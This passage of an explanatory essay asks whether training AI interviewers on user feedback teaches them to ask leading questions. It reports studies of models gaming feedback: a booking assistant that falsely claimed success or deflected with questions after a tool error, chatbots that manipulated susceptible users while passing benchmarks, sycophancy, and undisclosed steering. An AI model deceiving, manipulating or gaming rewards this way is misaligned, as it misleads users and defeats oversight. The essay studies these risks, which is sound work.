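The gain measured by human raters is about a fifth of the gain measured by Claude. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people scored only the sites that the researchers could deploy. Still, the owner ends up with the finished website, and by the human scores the interview improved it only slightly. The gap is also a reason for caution about the study's other results, since language models produced nearly all of its alignment scores.

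Zhou and colleagues hired a non-expert, the only real person to take part as a user, to work through ten cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the interviewer. After every three nodes, GPT-5 wrote a document from the answers so far, and the scores tended to rise as the interview went on. The user said the system allowed "detailed and in-depth control".

The test included only one user, so it can't show how much people differ in how readily they accept suggestions. That user also had a written brief from the researchers and could check suggested answers against it. The pottery owner has only a vague idea of the site, so the test may understate how easily an interviewer could lead an owner who is still deciding.

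### Training on "DontCare"

Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the interviewer. They first fine-tuned it on 700 examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Only the interviewer changed during this stage, while the same two models updated the tree and wrote the document throughout. The interviewer practised on the first two parts of the requirements document, and the researchers kept the other three for testing.

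The simulated user could answer a question, reply "DontKnow" if it was too technical, or reply "DontCare" if it concerned something outside the user's wishes. The first version of the reward depended only on the last of these replies:

user reward = −(number of "DontCare" replies ÷ number of turns)

The interviewer gets a separate reward for each node. If two of the eight replies at a node are "DontCare", the reward is −0.25. If none are, the reward is 0, the maximum. The reward doesn't depend on how the interviewer worded its questions or whether the answers were right, and "DontKnow" replies don't lower it.

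Zhou and colleagues reasoned that an interviewer that rarely gets the reply "DontCare" must be asking about things that matter to the user. This is largely true by design in their simulation, because the simulated user has to reply "DontCare" to any question the hidden document doesn't cover. Real users may also give that reply just to finish sooner.

On the parts that the interviewer had practised, the alignment score rose as "DontCare" replies became rarer, from 0.606 to 0.628 on the first part and from 0.554 to 0.590 on the second. Zhou and colleagues call this exciting because feedback from a non-expert during the conversation had improved a model that knew more than the non-expert did. The method would also allow training on live users, since counting "DontCare" replies doesn't require a hidden document.

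On the other three parts, the average score fell from about 0.500 to 0.487, with two parts getting worse and one getting slightly better. The researchers also tested the trained interviewer with GPT-5 updating the tree and writing the document, and the average for the same three parts rose from 0.606 to 0.614. They conclude that both their reward designs generalise to untrained parts, but for the user reward this holds only with GPT-5, not in the configuration they used for training.

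These changes are small, and another training run might reverse them. A fall of 0.013 is weak evidence that the interviewer learned to lead or to avoid difficult questions. It may have become too specialised in the first two parts. But improvement on the practised topics didn't reliably carry over to others, so a developer who tracked only the "DontCare" count could miss a decline elsewhere.

### Adding an expert's reward

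In the second version, Zhou and colleagues added an "expert reward." The expert is a language model that is given the hidden requirements, so this version needs an answer key that an ordinary user could never supply. The reward has two new components.

The first is the outcome reward, which is the alignment score of the finished document. Every node in the interview gets the same outcome reward, which makes it a blunt signal, because a good question about payment and a bad one about refunds share the credit equally. The second component, the progressive reward, addresses this by giving a node 1 if its summary adds to the coverage of the hidden requirements and 0 if it doesn't. For an interview with *n* nodes, the whole reward is:

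total reward = (sum of progressive and user rewards over all nodes) ÷ *n* + 0.5 × outcome reward

Suppose an interview makes progress at three of its four nodes, which adds 0.75 to the reward. If "DontCare" replies make up a tenth of the turns at each node, the user reward subtracts 0.1. A finished document that scores 0.6 adds 0.3, for a total of 0.95.

The table gives average alignment scores for the two parts used in training and the three parts kept for testing. The first two columns of scores come from the configuration used in training, and the last two from the one with GPT-5.

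| Reward used in training | Trained parts | Untrained parts | Trained parts, with GPT-5 | Untrained parts, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.606 |
| User | 0.609 | 0.487 | 0.653 | 0.614 |
| User and outcome | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.670 | 0.646 |
| User, outcome and progressive | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.687 | 0.640 |

The full combination did better than the user reward alone in every column. It also raised the average on the untrained parts in the training configuration, where the user reward alone had lowered it. This suggests that an interviewer learns to ask better questions when its reward depends on what the user really wanted.

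The outcome reward by itself was less consistent. Adding it to the user reward eliminated the gain on the trained parts in the training configuration, but helped with GPT-5. So the judgement on each node may matter as much as the judgement on the finished document. But the choice of surrounding models made more difference than any of the rewards. Before any reinforcement learning, using GPT-5 raised the average on the untrained parts from 0.500 to 0.606.

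None of the rewards depends on where a requirement came from. If the interviewer's summary includes a feature from the hidden document, the node can earn its progressive reward whether the user asked for the feature, accepted a suggestion or never heard of it. An interviewer that is good at guessing what a website needs would score well, and many owners would welcome a good guess. But the interviewer would not necessarily learn from this reward to let the owner answer first.

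Interviews also became shorter during training, both in total turns and in turns per node. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, and the higher scores on the trained parts support that interpretation. But interviews could also have become shorter because the interviewer dropped questions that might draw a "DontCare". If it had stopped asking the pottery owner about breakages, for example, the number of turns would also fall. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the topics the interviewer raised early and late in training.

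### What the interviewer asked

The published conversations contain several questions that a survey designer would want to rewrite. In one of the ten cases with the hired user, the task was to plan a tool that monitors how fast a website loads around the world. GPT-5 asked three questions at once, with a total of twelve options and terms such as "time to first byte", and the user replied, "Don't understand."

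GPT-5 then offered a simpler version with three options for each question. It marked one option for each as "recommended" and invited the user to reply "use recommended" if unsure. The user accepted the recommendations on how sensitive the alerts should be and how to define "slow", but chose global coverage over the recommended focus on mainland China and mobile or weak networks.

Simplifying the questions got the interview moving again. The user was able to resist the system's recommendation on coverage, but that choice was about geography and required no technical knowledge. On the two questions that were more technical, the user followed the system's recommendations.

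It matters which of those two answers the system records as a preference. The recommended answer on the definition of "slow" was "Not sure", which left the choice of measurements to the system, and few non-experts would object to that. How often to send alerts is different, because the person who receives them has to put up with the false alarms. GPT-5 described its recommended setting as "early detection without excessive noise" and warned that the more sensitive setting would be "noisier". It also placed its recommendation between two extremes. One-sided descriptions and middle positions both swayed answers in the survey experiments.

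"Use recommended" is close to a non-answer, but it leaves no gap in the requirements document. If the user had said "don't know", a reader of the document might have seen that the question was still open. "Use recommended" would also count as an answer under the user reward, because it isn't a "DontCare".

The alignment score would probably not have reflected any harm in this case. The part of the hidden document that Zhou and colleagues published beside the conversation covers ways to access and view the data and doesn't mention how sensitive alerts should be. The finished document fully met four of that part's nine requirements, partly met three, and left out access for other programs and a command-line tool. A different answer about alerts would not have changed any of those marks.

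In a second example, the interviewer asked whether a site should check all its content, monitor it afterwards or use a "tiered strategy". The user answered, "Don't know, maybe don't care." The interviewer then tried what it called a different angle, asking what mattered most for "content security" and offering "relaxed and open" or "stricter measures to ensure safety".

Zhou and colleagues use this exchange to show how the system prevents ambiguity from growing. Asking again was reasonable, and the new question is easier. But it introduces the subject as security and attaches the word "safety" to only one option. A more balanced version would be: "Should posts appear at once, with staff removing bad ones later, or wait until someone has checked them?" That takes a little longer to read, but the user can see what each choice would involve.

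The third example is milder. The hired user was planning a university website and picked three goals from a list, including brand and image. GPT-5 then asked what best conveys a "trustworthy academic institution". Nobody in the published extract had mentioned trust, and a university might prefer to look friendly or adventurous. The question would count as leading under the definition in *SparkMe* because it adds new content. The user chose authoritative information and professional design, and left "achievements and honors" unticked. The final document included a section on cultivating a trustworthy image and an instruction to showcase achievements.

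Much of this behaviour follows from the interviewer's written instructions. Zhou and colleagues tell it to use choices and rankings to make answering easier. If the user says "DontCare", it should skip the matter or try another angle. If the user's confidence is low, it should respond "with stronger guidance and more explanation".

Explanation and guidance can have opposite effects on an unsure user. An explanation makes the question easier, so the user has less need to satisfice, while a recommendation gives the kind of cue that Krosnick expects people to follow when a question is hard. The instruction is to provide both, and in the conversation about the monitoring tool, the simpler wording and the "recommended" marks came in the same message.

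Under the instructions, the interviewer may also ask whether its options cover what the user cares about, and it should change them if they don't. Two questions in the university interview offered "other" as a choice. These safeguards could catch a missing option but would be less effective against a recommended one, because a user who has just accepted the system's advice has no reason to think anything is missing.

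These examples show that the system could already ask leading questions, so reinforcement learning could make them more common without having to introduce them. They don't show that training taught an interviewer to lead. The conversations with the hired user came from GPT-5, which Zhou and colleagues did not train. They present the content review example among their tests of the basic method, before they turn to reinforcement learning.

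It is unknown whether the training taught Qwen to ask leading questions, because Zhou and colleagues report alignment scores, "DontCare" replies and the number of turns, but no measure of leading questions. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a language model, checked against expert judgements, to count leading questions in interviews by five AI systems with 450 people. A similar count of Qwen's questions before and after training would give a first answer.

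## The case that user feedback teaches leading questions

The argument has three premises: a user's answers affect the interviewer's reward, the wording of a question affects the answer, and training samples many wordings and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If all three are true, wordings that push answers towards a higher reward will become more common, whether or not those answers match what the user wants.

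The argument is strongest when it includes how much easier it is to get a usable reply than to find out what a user wants. An interviewer trying to learn what the pottery owner wants to do about broken pots has to think of the subject, explain it simply and get a busy person to consider it for a minute. It can get a usable reply just by marking one answer as the default. If both replies earn the same reward, training will probably find the default first, because it works on more users and more subjects. A more capable model still has this problem, since it can also write more persuasive questions and better predict who will go along with them.

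### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by definition when a developer counts replies, as Zhou and colleagues did with "DontCare". It is less obvious when users rate only the final result, such as a website, but the questions that led to it seem to affect that judgement too. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before the assistant made its recommendation. This half reported higher satisfaction and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in their instructions. They were also more likely to accept mistakes in parts of the decision that the questions had covered than in other parts.

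Some of the extra satisfaction was probably deserved, because the recommendations followed the preferences people had just expressed. The extra mistakes people let through are harder to defend. The questions were fair, with two options that each had a benefit and a drawback. If fair questions can make people less critical of the result, a reward based on acceptance may favour asking questions even when the answers are of little use.

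The survey experiments support the second premise, though many wording effects are small and some appear only in certain countries. Small effects may still be enough for training, because a company with millions of users can detect a difference of two percentage points. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from Cursor's live users as noisy and say that training needs large batches, which a popular product can collect.

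The third premise holds only if the model already asks some leading questions, because training can only reinforce wordings that the model produces. GPT-5 was already recommending answers in Zhou and colleagues' test, so this limit offers little protection in practice.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that wording shifts answers towards ones that get better feedback. If true answers get better feedback than suggested ones, the same process will favour questions that elicit true answers.

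### When asking a question sets the goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker goal is easier to achieve and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor goal yields 1.

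If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the way to get the most reward is to ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her reply and has in effect chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. To define the term, they take the average goal that the agent ends up with under a policy π:

average goal = Σ P(*h* | π) × E[*R* | *h*], summed over all possible histories *h*

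A history is a complete record of what the agent did and observed, and E[*R* | *h*] is the average reward function the agent would hold after that history. The process is unriggable if the expected value of E[*R* | *h*] over possible histories is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far. Here that expected value is "banker" for a child who asks the mother and "doctor" for one who asks the father, so the process is riggable.

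Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The average goal is then half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the parents may disagree, and then the goal depends on which parent the child asks. A stricter property, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, requires the goal to depend only on facts the agent can discover but can't change. The example would meet that standard if the parents always agreed.

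Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid, with the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope in different squares. Each step reduced the score by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before collecting the money and scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 under the banker's goal. Asking her served only to set its goal. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. Its goal therefore stayed half banker and half doctor, and it took the money for a score of 4.9. The same route scored −0.1 under the doctor's goal.

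In a third test, the parents' answers were independent, and the experimenters treated the mother's answer as the correct one. The agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a score of 5.2 by its own measure, but its expected score under the correct goal was 2.45. An interviewer that prefers easy questions would make a similar choice.

The theory fits some interviewers better than others. An interviewer might write the pottery owner's requirements document and receive a reward if the finished site passes a test against it. A site that only takes cards is easier to build than one that also handles cash on collection, so the process is riggable: the interviewer can raise its expected reward by getting the owner to ask for less. The "DontCare" penalty works differently, because the reward function stays the same whatever the user says. A leading question there would be an easy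 way to score well on a fixed measure.

Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the pottery owner, this could be what they would have written down before the interview began. The agent can still ask questions to discover that answer, but it can't gain by changing the answer. This is hard to apply to someone who would have written nothing about refunds. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and most interviews work that way.

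A question can change the person who answers it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. Its model tracks the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can alter that state as well as the outside world, and the person may score the same action differently after the change.

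In their definition, a policy influences the person if the likely course of those states differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that does best under it influences the person. The definition covers good teaching as well as manipulation.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and rates them −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates them +100 each time. If the system's reward is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its total after three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. From the third round onwards, influencing Bob yields more total reward than leaving him alone, even though he would have objected at the start.

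Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to asking for Bob's verdict at the end. That removes even the initial penalty, because Bob's original preferences are never counted. The same is true of an interviewer rated at the end of a session if its questions have changed what the owner thinks a good website is.

Training on immediate reactions doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out influence that takes many steps to earn a reward, but clickbait earns its reward immediately and disappoints people later, and a leading question may do the same. A longer-term reward could take into account the owner's annoyance when neighbours can't pay cash, but it would also let the system benefit from slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence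 or was so cautious that the best policy was often to do nothing.

### A booking assistant that questioned the trip

These theories show that an incentive can exist, but a model might never learn to exploit it in a real training run. The closest demonstration that a model can learn this is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), but it mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model far behind current ones.

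The researchers built four environments. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling and hoped for encouragement. In the second, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, they wanted to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event.

Williams and colleagues had a language model play the user and rate the replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if a thumbs-down. They trained the model being tested to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated model. That model had started with safety training and found new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, but harmful behaviour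 appeared within a few rounds. This removes some of the doubt about the third premise.

The booking environment is the most relevant to interviewers. In one conversation, a user wants tickets to *Hamilton*. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, the user supplies them, and the booking tool returns a database error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate an assistant poorly when it admitted to such an error.

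The trained model stopped admitting that the booking had failed. Sometimes it told the user the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it cast doubt on the plan with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It also carried on as if nothing had happened, for example by asking for more information.

The question about New York presupposes that the weather is a reason to stay at home, though it looks like a clarifying question and some travellers might be glad of the reminder. If the traveller agrees, the failed booking no longer matters. The request for more information evades the problem differently, by asking for details that are probably easy to give but of little use when the tool has already failed. Both questions help the assistant avoid a bad rating without helping the user get a ticket.

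This is good evidence that feedback can teach a model to ask questions that help it get reward, but weaker evidence about how often that would happen in an interview. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model discouraged a booking, but not how often it did so with a question. They put requests for more information in a leftover category of replies. The model was also hiding a failure, whereas an ordinary interviewer is still trying to find out what to do.

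Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that looked harmful from the training data. In the booking environment, this stopped the trained model from claiming false successes, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which made its questions more important. A filter can check a claim like "your tickets are booked" against the error message, but a question about the weather is harder to catch because it may contain nothing false.

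Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in some of the other environments, but no version tested was clearly the best. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on what the model learned, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people would probably give a therapy chatbot a poor rating for encouraging them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only some users rewarded such replies. The chatbot could read descriptions implying that these users were gullible or dependent on it, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice.

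The model could identify susceptible users even without the word "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their descriptions differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to use this preference to tell them apart. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with other users.

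An interviewer collects this sort of information throughout the interview. An owner who replies "you choose" to two technical questions has shown that they are willing to defer, and a trained policy could make recommendations only to such people. A developer who looked at the average interview might then see few leading questions.

Standard tests missed most of the change in the therapy chatbot. Williams and colleagues ran published benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to win their approval). The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users had been susceptible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety examples to the training data improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer relying on the benchmarks could have concluded that the fix had worked.

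### Was the feedback built to be gamed?

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour and then found that training produced it. The booking tool failed every time. In the harmful-advice environment, users who took the harmful option then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Real people also give imperfect feedback, because they enjoy agreement, judge too soon or can't see what the system did. Even if only a small minority give such feedback, the 2% result suggests that a model may learn to identify them. Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, so it was not limited to the Llama family of models. The experiments had no real users,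 but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the real people who evaluated their answers.

The reply works well for the therapy chatbot, where the danger comes from a few unusual users, but less well for leading questions. Hardly any owner can tell which payment options an interviewer left out, just as no traveller in the experiment could see the booking error. This susceptibility isn't limited to a minority of users, so the booking result is more relevant here than the 2% result.

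It is uncertain whether real travellers would reward the question about New York. Someone with a wedding to attend might find it irritating and give a thumbs-down, and training would then discourage it. Simulated travellers have no real plans at stake, so they may not react the same way. As of December 2026, no known study has repeated the booking experiment with real users.

### Feedback from real users

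Some companies have trained their products on user feedback and described what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

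Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, this should help with flattery that people come to regret, but it won't remove every incentive to influence users.

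The episode is limited evidence about leading questions. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Sycophancy also means following the user's views, whereas a leading question may push the user toward a new one. The two overlap when an interviewer guesses what a user already thinks and asks for confirmation. For example, if an owner says they like simple websites, asking "So you'd prefer card payment only?" is both sycophantic and leading.

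Research on earlier models suggests why users might rate leading questions highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared, and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. However, when the researchers optimised replies more strongly to score well on a model of human preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

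*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict which ones would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the original, a rise from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. A large company can therefore detect an effect this small.

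The trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, though Han and colleagues counted only questions at the end of a reply, such as an offer of further help. Users often left a heart when saying goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to end conversations, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. In one comparison, the original model asked an unhappy user, "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply dropped that question and offered a list of resources.

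Cursor's Composer instead asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. The problem was that the incentive to ask never reversed, so asking remained a safe choice no matter how many questions the model had already asked.

One product trained on live feedback asked fewer questions and another asked more. Both changes followed from what happened to be rewarded, as we would expect from the argument. Neither company reported whether its product's questions became more leading.

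Jackson and colleagues also give an argument against the pessimistic view. They say that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so their complaints expose each attempt to game the reward, much as a bug report would. In one of Cursor's tests, live training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and slightly increased the share of edits that programmers kept, which is evidence that it can help.

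This defence works best for failures that users notice. A programmer who asked for an edit and got a question can see that the edit is missing. The pottery owner who accepted card payment may complain months later, if at all, and is unlikely to blame the question. The people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release mostly seemed to like it, so their feedback favoured the flawed version.

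### Models that already lean

A model may already have a preferred answer before anyone trains it as an interviewer. The argument so far has left this out by assuming that a reward determines which way a question leads. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested six models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, from student debt to the choice between two software tools. They first made each model pick a side several times, in fresh conversations. They then asked for help with the same question on behalf of a user who leaned one way or the other.

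All six models could argue for either side when told to. When a user wanted help thinking through a public policy question, three models mostly followed the user's view, one pushed its own, and two usually declined to reach a verdict. The models pressed their own views hardest on moral dilemmas.

Across all subjects, 46% of replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% when it had picked the same side. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had its own view. In one case, a Qwen model had picked a software design called REST. A user who leaned towards the alternative, GraphQL, and asked for help deciding received arguments for REST.

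Pradhan and colleagues also altered the internal activity of three open models to push against the side each had picked. This reversed the average lean of the replies in two of them, so the models' own positions seem to cause some of the slant, at least in those two.

Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, since every model could set its view aside. That inference is reasonable, but they did not compare models before and after training on user feedback, so they can't tell which reward caused the differences. The study used language models to judge the replies, relied on a single template for each type of request, and did not include longer conversations. It also tested advice rather than questions. An interviewer can introduce the same slant by listing options and marking the one it favours "recommended", and the owner would have even less reason to suspect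 that the model had taken a side.

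## The case that the right reward teaches better questions

A developer can base an interviewer's reward on whether the finished website accepts the payment methods the pottery owner wanted, instead of on how the owner responded to the questions. If the interviewer recommends card payments and an owner who needs cash selects them, the site won't offer a cash option and the interviewer will score lower. Reinforcement learning makes low-scoring wordings rarer, so with this reward it should remove the leading questions that the pessimistic view expects it to spread.

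On this view, more capable models are safer. A model that searches harder for reward will still find wordings that distort answers, but it loses points for using them, even when they are too subtle for a reviewer to notice, so the developer doesn't need a list of suspect phrases. The reward also discourages the interviewer from keeping to easy subjects, because an interviewer that never gets to broken pots can't earn the points for them.

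User satisfaction would be a poor substitute for this reward. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were more satisfied after clarifying questions, even though they accepted more faulty results. A reward for meeting the task's requirements would have counted those results as failures.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out because of an answer. Pranav M R and colleagues illustrate it with a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is worth more. They define the value of asking question *a* after conversation *h* as:

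V(*a* | *h*) = E[ max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*) ] − max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is a possible result, such as a website, and *U*(*y*) is how well that result serves the user. E is an average over whatever the interviewer doesn't know, and each maximum is over all possible results. The first term is the average score if the interviewer chooses the best result for each answer the user might give. The second term is the score of the best result the interviewer could produce without asking.

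Suppose the interviewer is considering two questions for the pottery owner. It estimates that 60% of such owners want card payment alone and 40% want cash as well. The right payment options earn 10 points and the wrong ones earn nothing. It also estimates that the owner is equally likely to want a blue or a green header, and the right colour earns 1 point.

If the interviewer doesn't ask about payment, its best choice is card alone, which earns 6 points on average. An honest answer raises that to 10, so the question is worth 4 points. The colour question raises the average from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5. The colour question removes slightly more uncertainty, because the interviewer starts from an even split, but the payment question is worth eight times as much.

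Suppose the interviewer marks card as "recommended", and half of the owners who want cash tick card anyway. The interviewer gets payment right for the 60% who want only card and for half of the other 40%, so it earns 8 points on average. The recommendation halves the question's value, from 4 points to 2. If training samples both wordings equally often, the average score is 9. The plain wording scores 1 point above that average and the wording with the recommendation scores 1 point below, so each update makes the recommendation less likely.

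The developer doesn't have to calculate the value of each question. Asking about payment raises the expected score from 6.5 to 10.5, and then asking about colour raises it to 11, so the values of the two questions, 4 and 0.5, add up to the total improvement of 4.5. Pranav M R and colleagues use this property to justify a single reward at the end of the conversation. The starting score depends only on the request, so an interviewer that maximises its final score also maximises the total value of its questions, provided it makes good use of the answers.

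According to an old result in decision theory, free information can't lower the expected reward of someone who uses it well, because they can always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for AI assistants under certain conditions. The assistant must know how likely each kind of user is to give each answer. The question must also change only what the assistant knows, not the possible actions or their value to the user.

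Leading questions can break either condition. Suppose the interviewer recommends "card and cash", and four in five of the owners who want card alone tick that option. If the interviewer treats every tick as the owner's real preference, it gets payment right for 52% of owners and scores 5.2 points, less than the 6 it would have scored without asking. An interviewer that correctly accounted for the recommendation's effect would ignore the tick and keep its 6 points. If the recommendation changes what the owner wants, the second condition fails and the calculation no longer has a fixed goal.

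Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built an assistant that estimates these values during the conversation, without any training. It generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how a user with each of those wants would answer a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the effort of reading and replying. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. A system that always asked scored about six points lower than the assistant.

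These results support choosing questions by their value to the user, but all the users were simulated, and the researchers call tests with real people an important next step. Another weakness of the method is that the assistant will assign a leading question the same value as a neutral one if its imagined users answer both the same way.

### Earlier interviewers

The first interviewers built on large language models had no reward for good questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, instructed GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could. They recruited 388 people for experiments about which articles people like to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants answered the model's questions for up to five minutes, some wrote their own description, and others labelled examples.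 GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases.

Open questions from the model led to predictions at least as good as those from people's own descriptions, and better ones for articles and email addresses. People overestimated how much their own descriptions covered. Those who described their reading tastes rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles.

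Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences, by comparing the test judgements of people it had questioned with those of people who had written their own descriptions. They found no shift. This is mildly reassuring, but each method had only about 20 to 30 participants per subject, and comparing group averages would miss shifts in opposite directions. GPT-4 was also not rewarded for changing anyone's mind.

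Instructions alone didn't prevent poor questions. In one conversation, Mixtral, an open model, learned that a user liked post-apocalyptic fiction and was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about running as preparation for emergencies. Most of those turns would have earned nothing under a reward for discovering the user's tastes.

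In 2024, Zhang and colleagues directly compared two rewards for training a model to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous queries. They generated six clarifying questions for each query and trained two copies of the model on the same pairs of questions. For one copy, the better question in each pair was the one scored higher by a general-purpose reward model that rates single replies. For the other, it was the one that led more simulated users to the answer they expected.

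They scored the results with F1, which is high only when a system's answers are both correct and complete. On 1,960 test queries, a version of Llama 3 scored 0.315 before this stage of training, 0.309 after training on single replies and 0.365 after training on simulated outcomes. Two other models improved slightly with the first method and considerably more with the second. Both copies learned from the same candidate questions, so the difference must come from how the researchers scored those questions. However, the test measured nearly the same thing as the second method's reward, and its simulated users knew the right answer from the start, so a badly worded question was unlikely to change their minds.

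### Recovering hidden details

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R and colleagues, October 2026) tests the optimistic view more fully. It applies reinforcement learning to whole interviews, then tries the trained interviewer on real people.

The interviewer has to recover facts that the researchers removed from a photograph's description. A language model rated each fact's importance from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed between 1 and 15 facts, choosing important ones more often. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole. The eight missing facts included the black horse and buggy shown on the sign, rated 0.9, and a tree in the scene, rated 0.5.

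The interviewer was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It saw only the request and could ask one question for each hidden fact. The simulated user had the full description and followed these rules:

- Answer only what the interviewer asked, truthfully and in one or two short sentences.
- Never volunteer a detail.
- If a question covers several specific things, answer only the most relevant one.
- If a question is completely open, reveal nothing and ask for a specific one.
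- If the description doesn't contain the answer, express no preference.

The reward measured how much of the intent the interviewer recovered. Another model checked whether the interviewer's final description stated or clearly implied each hidden fact. Importance ratings affected which facts the researchers hid, but each hidden fact counted equally towards the reward. Weighting the facts by importance made almost no difference to the results.

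On 78 descriptions kept for testing, the untrained interviewer recovered 27.7% of the hidden facts and the trained one recovered 78.2%. The improvement came from the model's questions and its use of the answers, not from learning what photographs usually contain. When the researchers had both versions write descriptions without asking anything, the untrained one recovered 14.8% of the facts and the trained one 13.6%.

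The researchers trained another version with an impatient user, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9%, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with a patient user. Training with impatient users brought no clear benefit, and the researchers used the patient-trained version with real people.

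### Trying the interviewer on people

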